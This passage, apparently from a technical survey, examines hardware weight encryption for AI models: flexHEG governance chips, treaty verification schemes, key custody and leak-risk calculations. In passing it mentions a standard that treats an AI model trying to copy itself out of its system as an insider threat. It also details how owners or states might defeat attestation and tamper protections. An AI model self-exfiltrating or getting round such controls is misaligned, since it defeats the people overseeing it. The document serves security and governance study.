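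A permanent fallback is another possible safeguard. If an owner refused an update, the chip would return to a minimal ruleset that allowed, for example, small clusters or programs already approved as safe. Nobody could abolish the owner's right to this fallback, which also means that nobody could reliably repair a flaw in its rules. Petrie and colleagues had hoped to build in limits on what future updates could do. In 2025 they judged this probably infeasible for early devices, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check. They also saw little guarantee that those in charge would agree to limit their own power.

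They conclude that the best way to avoid forced reporting is probably to use flexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates. Such a system would not give governments a new means of coercion, but it could not force an unwilling owner to keep weights encrypted. Binding commitments are a partial compromise because the owner chooses whether to accept the rule.

The guarantee processor could also become a target for outside attackers, since it has extensive access to the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues want a simple, public and thoroughly tested design. They would also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

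### Cost and effects on open models

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1 or 2 percent normally, 5 percent to satisfy regulation, and 20 percent with high-level support. They do not estimate what a finished unit would cost. They estimate that an outside research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its four projects add up to at least 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the final integration.

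Maintenance could be expensive too. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians cannot open an enclosure, one failed part may make every chip inside unusable. Sealing each accelerator separately would reduce the loss, and larger enclosures could contain spare chips.

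The export rule would also end the ordinary publication of weights for any model above the training threshold. Petrie and colleagues reply that a developer could still release such a model for anyone with a flexHEG chip to run. However, the model would not be open in the usual sense, because users could not run it on other hardware or modify it without approval, and researchers could not examine the weights. Models below the threshold could still be published unencrypted, and the rule could not withdraw weights that are already public.

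*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, and points to a narrower use of protected hardware. In DistilLock, a design by Mohanty and colleagues (2025), a proprietary model runs inside an enclave on the user's device and helps train another model there. The user gets a customised model without seeing the original weights. The design protects one company's model but does not stop other developers from publishing theirs.

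### Prototypes

The 2024 memo rated the components of flexHEG between 2 and 6 on a scale of technological readiness and set a target of at least 7. It predicted that a coordinated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the interim report, engineers were already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all the security requirements.

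In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, but reported no test results. Such measurements might help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. But a device that only measures power is not on the data path, so it could not encrypt weights or block their export.

Petrie and colleagues also cite OpenMined's prototype for private evaluations. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, uses existing confidential computing to test a model while hiding the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The prototype demonstrates one use of flexHEG, but the hardware's owner can still run the same model elsewhere without protection. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described full governance built into chips as unavailable for most hardware.

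## Weight encryption in treaty verification proposals

States that make an agreement about AI will want to verify that the others are complying. Since 2023, researchers have published designs for doing this. Most focus on training and would check who owns the AI chips and whether anyone is using them for a training run that the agreement forbids. They use weights mainly as evidence of what the chips have done. Some proposals would also have the hardware keep weights encrypted, but two rival governments would then both have to trust that hardware.

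### Snapshots of weights as evidence

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could detect a forbidden training run after it has happened. The firmware on each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It would then compute a hash of the copy, and either keep the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a copy was made.

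Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes of model weights logged on them, and ask the owner for a transcript of the training that produced those weights, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. They would test whether the training described in the transcript produces the logged weights, ideally without repeating the whole run, and then check whether it followed the rules. The technical problems Shavit leaves open include how to test transcripts reliably.

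Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. Suppose a country owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, and the forbidden part of a run takes about 10²⁵ operations, enough to occupy 314 of them for a year. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence from the past 30 days is q = (314/100,000) × (1 − e⁻³), or about 0.3 percent. A 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip requires n inspections, where 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 0.9, which gives 771 a year. The calculation assumes that the run continues to at least twice the permitted total, because snapshots from before it passes the limit look like those of a legal run.

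Shavit estimates that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit's scheme does not bind the weights to hardware. If a forbidden training run succeeds, its owner can copy the weights without detection and run the model on consumer GPUs. Shavit calls the spread of dangerous trained models a major challenge but leaves it out of scope.

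### Why a hash does not bind

A hash identifies a weight file but does not stop anyone who holds an unencrypted copy from running the model, whether or not an inspector has the hash. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, the same length as the data key for an encrypted weight file.

A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it is a poor way to find copies that an owner wants to hide, because changing a single weight slightly produces a different hash and barely changes the model's behavior. Hashes therefore work best when the owner wants to prove a match, or when firmware outside the owner's control computes them, as in Shavit's scheme.

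*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how hashes could show a state that the model it tested is the same one its rival deploys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could hash the weights and the program during the test and again during deployment, and the chip would sign both results for an inspector to compare. In 2024, the TEEs on NVIDIA's H100 worked only with a single GPU, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state. Developers also often change a model between testing and release, and even a small change would produce a different hash. A tamper-resistant record of every change might show that the final version differs only slightly from the tested one.

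*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work. For deployment, it suggests hardware licences that detect unauthorised inference code. These licences would control what a chip may run, but would not require anyone to encrypt weights.

### Guarded buildings and limited networks

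Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state belongs to RAND's highest attacker class, physically possesses the chips and may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. If an agreement sets rules for how states use a model, inspectors first have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart discuss four ways to do this.

| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights in the data centre that trained the model, or in a few others | Security must hold against the state that runs the data centre |
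| Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them | Those chips may not be secure enough |
| Carry out a small part of every computation, such as one layer of the model, in a monitored data centre | Nobody else must be able to reproduce that part |
| Restrict nearly all AI chips to approved models | Some chips will escape the scheme, and some models run on consumer hardware |

The paper finds the first approach the most promising and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop. It treats the second, hardware binding, as an alternative with an unsolved security problem, and calls the third speculative. The fourth would take an estimated two to six years and depends on very high chip coverage.

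A developer's guards normally protect its weights from outsiders, but under a treaty the likely thief may be the state that employs the guards. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that states cooperate on securing the sites that hold the weights and monitor those sites continuously. They also advise against putting AI data centres on military bases, where foreign inspectors would see too much.

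Another of their proposals resembles the "fixed set" of chips in RAND's 2024 working paper. In their example, a set of 128 chips has an outside connection fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. States could impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. The limit would also slow the export of weights, but only binding would keep an exported copy unreadable.

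### Encryption as part of an agreement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, proposes binding the weights of powerful models to approved devices. Chips with a flexHEG unit, a tamper-protected processor that can block an accelerator's work, would not send these weights to unapproved devices. Aarne and Petrie call this a "logical wall" around a group of trusted devices. The wall would not stop anyone from training a new model outside it, so states would need other ways to verify that no large training runs were taking place elsewhere.

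The same mechanism could let a leading state share a model with a rival. The rival could run the model privately on its own flexHEG chips but not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leading state could not take the model back. Sharing might reassure a state that is falling behind in AI and might otherwise consider using force while it still has a military advantage. The chips could also block a new model from running until its owner had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party. They expect states to enforce sharing by other means, perhaps in exchange for a market price.

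An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applies the idea to exports. A country would sell AI chips abroad together with models that run only on hardware of this kind. The seller sets conditions for its customers, which requires less mutual trust than an agreement between rivals. IFP recommends a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, that would first aim to demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG study, so the essay is not independent support for the design.

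### Chips that two rivals could trust

Suppose two states agree to keep their most capable models on approved devices. Neither will rely on a chip that the other designed alone.

Aarne and Petrie think commercial designs would probably not be secure enough, because manufacturers rush to release products and plan for weaker attackers. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which develops a root of trust that anyone can examine, offer a better starting point. But a public design can still contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that A and B design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to the other. They consider this particularly important for the enclosure, because engineers can check a processor's logic more rigorously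 than its physical defences.

If the two states cannot work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, much as a flexHEG device can combine processors from several manufacturers. With only two processors, the device would lock if their outputs differed. The states could also nest two enclosures, one supplied by each state. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might, for example, raise overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

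Alternatively, A and B could build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have A and B exchange guarantee processors this way, because a hidden flaw in the processor might let A restrict what B can do with its own chips.

Representatives of both states would also oversee production at each factory, and the machines might need authorisation before they could make any design other than the approved one. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would take about one in a thousand finished devices, attack it and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design.

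The sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If someone slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors sample at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For a single altered device, the chance is 0.1 percent. This matters for weights because, as Aarne and Petrie note, extracting a model may require compromising only one device. They would assign devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not count on receiving the one it had altered.

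An owner could take apart a device after delivery, even if it left the factory in perfect condition. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of devices, random visits, cameras that cannot see what the chips are computing, and logs of when each device was switched off. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. But a government could still claim that some chips had gone missing. Refusing to renew those chips' licences would prevent their further use but would not recover weights that someone had already extracted.

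### Verification without access to the weights

Aarne and Petrie describe the parts of such a system separately. Combined, they would let A show B that a model had stayed on approved devices:

1. A and B register the approved devices and agree on the firmware.
2. A trains the model on registered chips. Before a chip passes on any weights, it checks the receiving chip's attestation and refuses if the firmware does not support the export rule.
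3. A asks its devices for a signed statement that the weights have stayed on approved hardware. A reads the statement before sending it, so it knows exactly what it is disclosing.
4. B checks the signature, the firmware version and the devices' entries in the register.
5. B chooses some of the registered devices, and inspectors look for signs of tampering.

B receives the statement but never the weights. The data centre could be cut off from outside networks except to send these short statements. The statement is only as reliable as the enclosures, because A could extract a key from its own chip and use it to sign a false one. The physical inspections are meant to deter this, and both states would probably also ask their intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

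Other verification methods can reveal more. For example, an inspector might repeat part of a declared training run to confirm that it happened as described. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". Inspectors could also examine the code, but they might learn secrets from it. Shavit would have owners submit hashes of their training transcripts and carry out the checks jointly with the inspectors, without giving the inspectors direct access to the underlying data. Binding reduces the risk of exposing secrets because the chips do most of the checking, but both states then have to trust the chips far more.

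### When a state withdraws

What happens to the weights when a state leaves depends on whether the chips only report on their use or also enforce rules.

If they only report, A can stop providing statements at any time and copy its weights to any machine. B would notice that the statements had stopped and could abandon its own commitments. Both states would still have all their computing power, so a race could begin very quickly.

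If the chips enforce the agreement's rules, they keep doing so after a state withdraws. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all of the major states in the agreement must sign any change to the rules, so the withdrawing state cannot remove the rule on exporting weights by itself. It can start making unrestricted chips, but that takes time and gives the other members a chance to react. Weights already on the approved devices would stay there unless the withdrawing state managed to break an enclosure.

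But enforcement also gives B power over A, because devices lock when their firmware expires. If B refused to sign the next update, A could lose the use of its chips and of every model stored only on them. A government that foresaw this would have a strong reason to secretly keep an unencrypted copy of its weights. The promise that a state cannot take back a model it has shared also depends on who can keep the firmware valid.

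To reduce this risk, Aarne and Petrie suggest that one state, or a majority, could extend the life of the existing firmware. However, a state could then agree to a stricter rule in public while secretly extending the old firmware in some of its data centres. A permanent fallback ruleset would also help, but they think it would be hard to support in early versions of the technology.

They also use a simple model to work out when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. A state expects to gain by defecting only if W(1 − d)p is greater than 1. With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, p must exceed 0.74. With W = 2 and the same d, a p of 0.56 is enough.

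These inputs are assumptions, and the paper also misstates a threshold. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable for any p if d exceeds 1/W, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W. For W = 1.5, the threshold is one third rather than two thirds.

The model still helps explain why Aarne and Petrie tend to prefer agreements based on verification. If A secretly found a way around enforced rules, B's chips would remain restricted while B looked for a way to unlock them, so A's chance of winning could be high. Under a verification agreement, B could respond as soon as it detected the violation. They conclude that verification agreements would probably be more stable, if the agreements address the risks. But if A exports an unencrypted copy of its weights, B can't make that copy unusable, though it can respond by exporting its own weights or restarting its own training.

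### Secure weight modules as treaty equipment

In 2026, Gekker and colleagues suggested that their secure weight modules could also support multilateral verification. They have not developed this into a treaty procedure or settled who would hold the keys, which would be one of the first questions in any negotiation.

A module with a few fixed functions might be easier for two states to inspect than a general-purpose accelerator with a flexHEG unit. However, the module is mainly for inference, so its owner has to train the model elsewhere, and at least one copy of the weights exists outside the module before loading. To show that a model runs only in modules, a state would have to let inspectors follow the weights from training to loading and confirm that every other copy was destroyed.

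### Copies made before binding began

No binding scheme can rule out an earlier unencrypted copy of the weights, because encrypting a file creates a second file and leaves the original unchanged. A state could give inspectors a correctly encrypted model, pass every attestation check and still have the original on a disk in another building. Copying a file requires no AI chips and would not appear in a training log.

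Weight encryption can support a limited claim about models trained on approved devices from the start, namely that their weights never left those devices. The export logs that Petrie and colleagues proposed could show this if the logs were complete and nobody had opened any of the devices. The logs cannot cover a model whose training began on ordinary chips, or weights that the owner exported before the rule applied.

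The treaty proposals mostly deal with earlier copies of the weights indirectly. Scher and Thiergart would keep weights inside the data centre where they were trained, which helps only if monitoring starts before anyone has made a copy. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and giving inspectors the right to interview people who work on AI. These methods could reveal a hidden copy, because whoever made it, and perhaps others, would know about it. States could introduce them within a year, but a lack of reports from staff would not prove that no copy existed.

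Aarne and Petrie focus more on controlling computing power. They propose taking a census of existing AI chips, inspecting data centres that use chips without flexHEG, and perhaps adding flexHEG units to some older chips. A state with a hidden copy of a model would then have fewer places to run it on a large scale. They also suggest that observers match each publicly available model to a declared training run. This could expose a secretly trained model if its owner released it, but not a spare copy of a declared model, because the original and the copy come from the same run.

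Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs, although small numbers of them can run or fine-tune some models. They reason that malicious users would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models if flexHEG protected legitimate development. That holds for models trained under the scheme, but a copy made before the agreement could leak and run on the exempt hardware. They also argue that governance needs to keep up with the most capable models rather than control every older one indefinitely. On that view, the earlier copies would matter less as newer models overtook them, but only if the states installed the approved devices before they began training those newer models.

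## Attackers, key holders and chip coverage compared

The proposals use similar cryptography but differ in which attackers they aim to stop, who holds the keys and which chips must take part. In the table below, "owner" means the owner of the chips, which may be a cloud provider or a customer rather than the model's developer. "Not specified" means the proposal does not address the point. The row on secure data centres follows the SL5 Standard. Few proposals specify what one failure would expose, so most entries in the last column are inferences from how the designs work.

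| Family | Strongest attacker claimed | Is the owner an attacker? | Who holds the keys | Chips that must take part | What one failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial attested accelerators | Someone who controls the host, network and storage, but mostly without long physical attacks | Yes, unless the owner has a laboratory | Model owner or its cloud provider (weights); chip vendor (chip identity) | Those on which the developer runs the model | All weights on that machine; a stolen identity key may also open other models |
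| Secure weight modules | OC5 | Not specified | Not specified | The modules that hold the model | Not specified |
| Secure data centres | OC5, including insiders and supply chain attacks | No, but its employees are | Developer, with two people approving sensitive operations; chip maker signs firmware | Accelerators that handle the weights | The weights in one enclave, although a limit on outgoing data slows their removal |
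| Governance chips | Owners with physical access, though a state could probably open a device | Yes | The chips (weights); a named group (rule updates) | For a binding rule, nearly all accelerators that could train or run the models | The whole model, permanently, if the opened chips hold all of it |
| Treaty schemes | A state with OC5 resources that possesses the chips | Yes | Varies: a regulator, a treaty body, safety evaluators or several states | Nearly all such accelerators, perhaps except consumer GPUs | The model, which can then run on any chip outside the scheme |

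An OC5 rating in the table describes a goal. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate an attacker of this class, so a developer cannot buy a full test of an OC5 claim. They add that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

### Who each design can stop

Remote intruders have only a network connection and whatever passwords or software flaws they can find. Attested accelerators are well suited to stopping them, and the SL5 Standard also removes the network connection.

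Attestation protects better against a cloud provider's staff than against the developer's own staff. A provider's employee who copies a server's memory gets only encrypted data. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could deceive or recruit someone at the developer who is allowed to edit the key service's release policy, or break into that person's workstation.

Thiergart and colleagues address insiders with five levels of staff vetting. Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance. Each could hold part of a secret, so neither could act alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, or whether it would need government help. They also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the system as a kind of insider,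 but the 2026 draft has no measures specifically for this.

Cloud operators can shut down, copy or reconfigure a customer's servers without breaking in, because they run the machines and the administration tools. Amazon designed its Nitro system to prevent its operators from accessing customers' data, and includes this guarantee in its terms of service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders may find such a guarantee hard to check. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's claims in 2023.

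Owners with unlimited physical access are harder to defend against. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert owners, who want to avoid detection, and overt owners, who do not mind being caught. Visible signs of tampering may deter only the covert ones. In April 2025, they judged that checks running in ordinary TEEs were probably not secure against sophisticated owners with unrestricted physical access. They thought such checks might still be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

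A state that can tamper with the supply chain may compromise a chip before the developer receives it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They ask developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests could find a missing or faulty function but would miss a backdoor that stayed inactive during testing.

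Using several suppliers offers some protection against this. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer, so that one compromised product does not expose the traffic. An accelerator is harder to protect this way because it needs the decrypted weights to run the model.

### Four kinds of key

Four separate powers determine who controls a model. Three come from cryptographic keys. The fourth is the right to approve software, which usually means controlling a signing key or a list of approved measurements.

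| Power | What its holder could do | What its holder could block |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity key | Sign false statements in that chip's name | Attestation by that chip, by destroying the key |
| Vendor's certificate root | Certify a fake chip as genuine | Attestation by new chips, by refusing to certify them, or by existing ones, by revoking their certificates |
| Weight-encryption key | Decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted with that key | Any new start of the model that needs the key |
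| Right to approve software | Approve a program that copies the weights out | Programs and updates, and the chip itself if it stops working without updates |

Someone who holds the encrypted weights may need only one of these powers to read them. The weight-encryption key decrypts them directly. A stolen identity key, or a fake chip with a genuine certificate, can be used to get that key from a broker. An approved malicious program can read the weights after an uncompromised chip has decrypted them.

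Giving each power to a different party may therefore let each of the four leak the weights without the others' agreement, and several may each be able to stop the model from running. To prevent any party from acting alone, a scheme has to divide each power or add a check on it. For example, a broker that accepts only the registered keys of named chips would reject a newly certified fake. Requiring two organisations to approve the loading program would make it harder for either to add code that copies the weights.

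Anyone who can change the key service's release policy effectively holds the weight-encryption key, even if the key never leaves a hardware security module.

### What each holder could do

A developer normally controls the weight-encryption key and approves the software that loads its model. It can run or publish the model and refuse access to everyone else. It would control the identity keys and the certificate root only if it designed its own chips, or if a manufacturer let it install its own keys. A developer that had all four powers would not need any other party's keys or approval. This may suit a company that fears theft, but regulators would have no technical way to stop the company from removing the encryption.

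A cloud provider can get access to the weight-encryption key if the developer keeps it in the provider's key service. The provider can approve software if it builds the loader or controls the list of accepted versions. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, so they could control those chips' identity keys and certificates. The developer would then rely on the provider's own signature as evidence that the provider could not read the weights. A provider can also block a model without any key by switching off the servers.

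A chip vendor usually creates the identity keys and controls the certificate root. Under the SL5 Standard, accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and this firmware implements memory isolation, attestation and encryption. A vendor that signed a malicious version could disable all three. It could also lock out a customer by revoking certificates, or leave known flaws open by withholding updates. The vendor does not normally hold the weight-encryption key, but may not need it. A government with authority over the vendor could try to make it use these powers.

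*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a scheme called "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model on authorised hardware, but to deploy it elsewhere they need a decryption key from an oversight body, which could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

Model locking would let the regulator delay a release until it had assessed the risks, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model inside the authorised environment. A regulator that held the keys for many developers would be an attractive target, since a thief could use the stolen keys to decrypt several companies' models. Under flexHEG's export rule, the regulator signs an approval and the keys stay on the chips, which avoids this risk.

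The regulator could also certify each chip when its owner registered it, and so decide which chips could join the scheme. If it also approved software, it could require particular safeguards in every program that loads a covered model. A malicious or mistaken approval could expose the weights, so developers would have reason to want a say in approvals.

Several states could divide the weight-encryption key so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests requiring several parties to authorise a release jointly. The states could apply the same method to firmware signatures and the certificate root. Identity keys are harder to share because each one normally stays inside a chip, but the states could each install their own security processor and require a signature from every processor.

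Requiring more states to agree makes theft less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose that each of five states independently has a 95 percent chance of approving a legitimate request. If all five must approve, any one of them can block the model, and the request succeeds about 77 percent of the time. If any three are enough, it succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose also that a thief has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each state's share. The chance of stealing all five is about 3 in 10 million, but the chance of stealing at least three is about 1 in 900.

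### Protecting one developer's fleet

A developer that only wants to protect its own model needs secure chips wherever the decrypted weights will be. The SL5 Standard, for example, requires its accelerator protections only inside Weight Enclaves. Less sensitive models can run on other machines in the isolated network.

Even one fleet can be difficult to cover if it includes several makes of accelerator. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (early 2026), the blogger elsiejang1 compared the chips used by leading American developers. Anthropic was using NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. OpenAI was using NVIDIA chips and had announced plans to add AMD accelerators and custom chips developed with Broadcom.

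Based on public documentation, elsiejang1 concluded that only NVIDIA's accelerators supported confidential computing on the chip itself:

- NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100 in 2023 and extended it in its Blackwell accelerators.
- AMD's Instinct accelerators have no enclave of their own. They can join a TEE on an AMD processor through an encrypted connection, so their protection depends on that processor.
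- Google's TPUv7 has a root of trust and checks its software at startup, but lacks on-chip memory encryption according to the public documentation. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator.
- Amazon can verify software before it decrypts weights, but the documentation for Trainium and Inferentia does not show memory encryption equivalent to NVIDIA's protection.

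However, memory encryption is not a clear dividing line. elsiejang1 also reports that the H100 protects its memory through access controls rather than by encrypting it while the chip runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible enforcement methods, considers the H100 the most relevant existing option for governance because its TEE is on the accelerator. It still concludes that accelerator TEEs need research and development before they are secure enough for this use.

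Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" at its highest security level, but Google's own chips still lacked that capability in October 2025. Google's cloud did offer NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing.

A chip may support confidential computing even though the service running on it does not offer the feature to customers. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered TEE-protected inference through its API. Customers therefore could not use the API to verify that an answer came from a model inside a TEE, though the providers may still have used TEEs internally.

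Mixed fleets also create work for the key broker. Gekker and colleagues point out that there is no common attestation standard for technologies as different as AMD's processor TEEs and NVIDIA's GPUs. The broker has to interpret each type of evidence, and an error with any one type could lead it to release the key to an unsafe machine. According to elsiejang1, NIST's hardware security guidance did not yet cover confidential computing on accelerators, so developers had little official guidance on what to require.

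### Constraining every use of a model

Whether a rule can constrain all use of a model also depends on chips outside the scheme, because someone could use them to train a model the rule never covered or to run an escaped copy.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would therefore require developers to carry out large or high-risk training runs on chips that support model locking. Inspectors would audit training sites, and an unauthorised public release could reveal a violation. However, neither would necessarily expose a model that its developer trained and used secretly on other chips.

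*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a similar gap. Declared chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model, but this would not reveal clusters that a state had not declared. The paper suggests that tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work could address this, but warns of major technical difficulties and serious trade-offs. Such chips would restrict an undeclared cluster only if it were built from them, so a state with a stock of older chips or its own chip factory could avoid the restriction.

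*The Open-Weight Paradox* also calls for anti-cloning protections, which would prevent someone from secretly copying a protected model or restoring it from an earlier state. Attestation shows what a machine is running, but does not by itself show how many machines are running the same model. Anti-cloning protections could help count those machines within the scheme, but would not affect weights that had already left it unencrypted.

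The percentage of chips covered can make a scheme seem more complete than it is. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 H100s, a scheme that covered 99 percent of them would still leave out 1,000. Only 314 are needed to carry out 10²⁵ operations of forbidden training in a year, less than a third of that number.

Running a finished model takes even fewer chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights of a 1 TB model, though prompts and intermediate results would require a few more. The 1,000 uncovered chips could hold about 76 copies of the weights. Limiting the number of uncovered chips might prevent someone from offering a stolen model to millions of users, but a small group could still run it for its own purposes.

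Coverage would also change as companies replaced their chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long flexHEG chips would take to displace older ones, but only in frontier AI development. Older chips could still be useful for running stolen models after developers stopped training new ones on them. A rule on all use would therefore have to deal with old chips for longer than a rule on frontier training.

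### How the risk grows with the number of chips

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of how secure any real chip is. Suppose that one key opens the weights on N chips, each of which holds the whole model. While the key is in use, each chip independently has a probability p of leaking the key or the decrypted weights. The probability that no chip leaks them is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of exposure is

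1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 10,000 chips each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent. With 1,000 chips, it is about 9.5 percent. To keep it below 1 percent with 10,000 chips, each chip's chance of failing would have to be no more than about one in a million.

A few weak chips can account for most of the risk in a mixed fleet. Suppose that 9,000 chips each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The overall chance of exposure is about 9 percent. If the developer adds 1,000 chips, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the total rises to about 66 percent. The developer could avoid this increase by keeping its most valuable model off the weaker chips.

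Real failures may be correlated because many chips share the same firmware, vendor certificates and loading program. If a shared flaw has a probability c of exposing the weights, independently of the individual failures, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose better chips reduce p to one in ten million. The risk from individual failures among 10,000 chips would then be only about 0.1 percent. But a 1 percent chance of a shared failure would raise the overall risk to about 1.1 percent, and using fewer chips would hardly reduce it.

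Petrie and Aarne describe a failure that could affect many chips. An enclosure could generate a secret from its own physical properties and use it to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs. Opening the enclosure would destroy the secret and disable the chip. But an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it to restart every chip they had opened, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer might be able to leak it. Restarting the chips would not necessarily reveal weights encrypted with a secret that the enclosure had destroyed.

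Outdated cryptography could be another common cause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium that engineers cannot easily replace cryptographic functions built into hardware. If an algorithm became unsafe, owners might have to replace every chip that used it, and those chips would be at risk until they did.

Correlated failures can lower the chance that a particular model leaks. If each of 10,000 chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and they all failed together, the chance of exposure would be 0.01 percent, compared with 63 percent if they failed independently. For a single model, it makes little difference whether one chip leaks the weights or all of them do. But if the chips held many different models, a shared failure could expose all of them at once.

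Giving each chip a separate key would not change the 63 percent result if every chip still held the whole model and failures exposed the decrypted weights. All the copies would decrypt to the same weights. Separate keys do limit the damage when a thief steals only a key, because that key opens only one copy. The owner can also revoke it without interrupting the other chips.

Separate keys help more if each chip can decrypt only part of the model. Suppose that the 10,000 chips form 1,250 groups of eight, and each chip in a group holds a different eighth of the weights. A thief who wants the complete model needs at least one failure among the 1,250 chips that hold each part. With p = 0.0001 and independent failures, the chance is

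[1 − (1 − p)¹²⁵⁰]⁸,

or about 4 in 100 million. This assumes that no other component can decrypt the whole model, as the protected virtual machine in NVIDIA's reference design can. Someone who had learned how to open one GPU would also find it easier to open the other seven.

If an owner deliberately attacks its chips, its chance of extracting the weights can depend more on the number of attempts than on the size of the fleet. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A tamper response that destroys the chip after each failed attempt makes the attack more expensive, and inspectors might notice the missing chips.

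## What has been deployed by late 2026

Companies already sell many of the parts that weight binding needs, but this does not show that any developer uses them to protect a leading model. The table therefore grades the evidence in five steps: a published design, a prototype, a product on sale, a developer's confirmation that it uses the product with closed frontier weights (the unpublished weights of one of the most capable models of the time), and an independent test of that use. Each case is placed on the highest step that public evidence up to 1 December 2026 supports.

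| Step | Cases | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Secure weight modules; flexHEG chips that enforce an export rule; treaty schemes; RAND's secure inference data centre | 2023 to 2026 |
| Prototype | AIGovTool; the Weight Custody Manifest | 2023; September 2026 |
| Product on sale | Cloud servers with confidential NVIDIA H100s; Corvex's Secure Model Weights; Fortanix's key release for Kubernetes | 2024; March 2026; October 2026 |
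| Confirmed use with closed frontier weights | Google's Gemini on customers' premises, by Google's own account | Preview from August 2025; Google's account is undated |
| Independent test of that use | No confirmed case | December 2026 |

### Confidential accelerators

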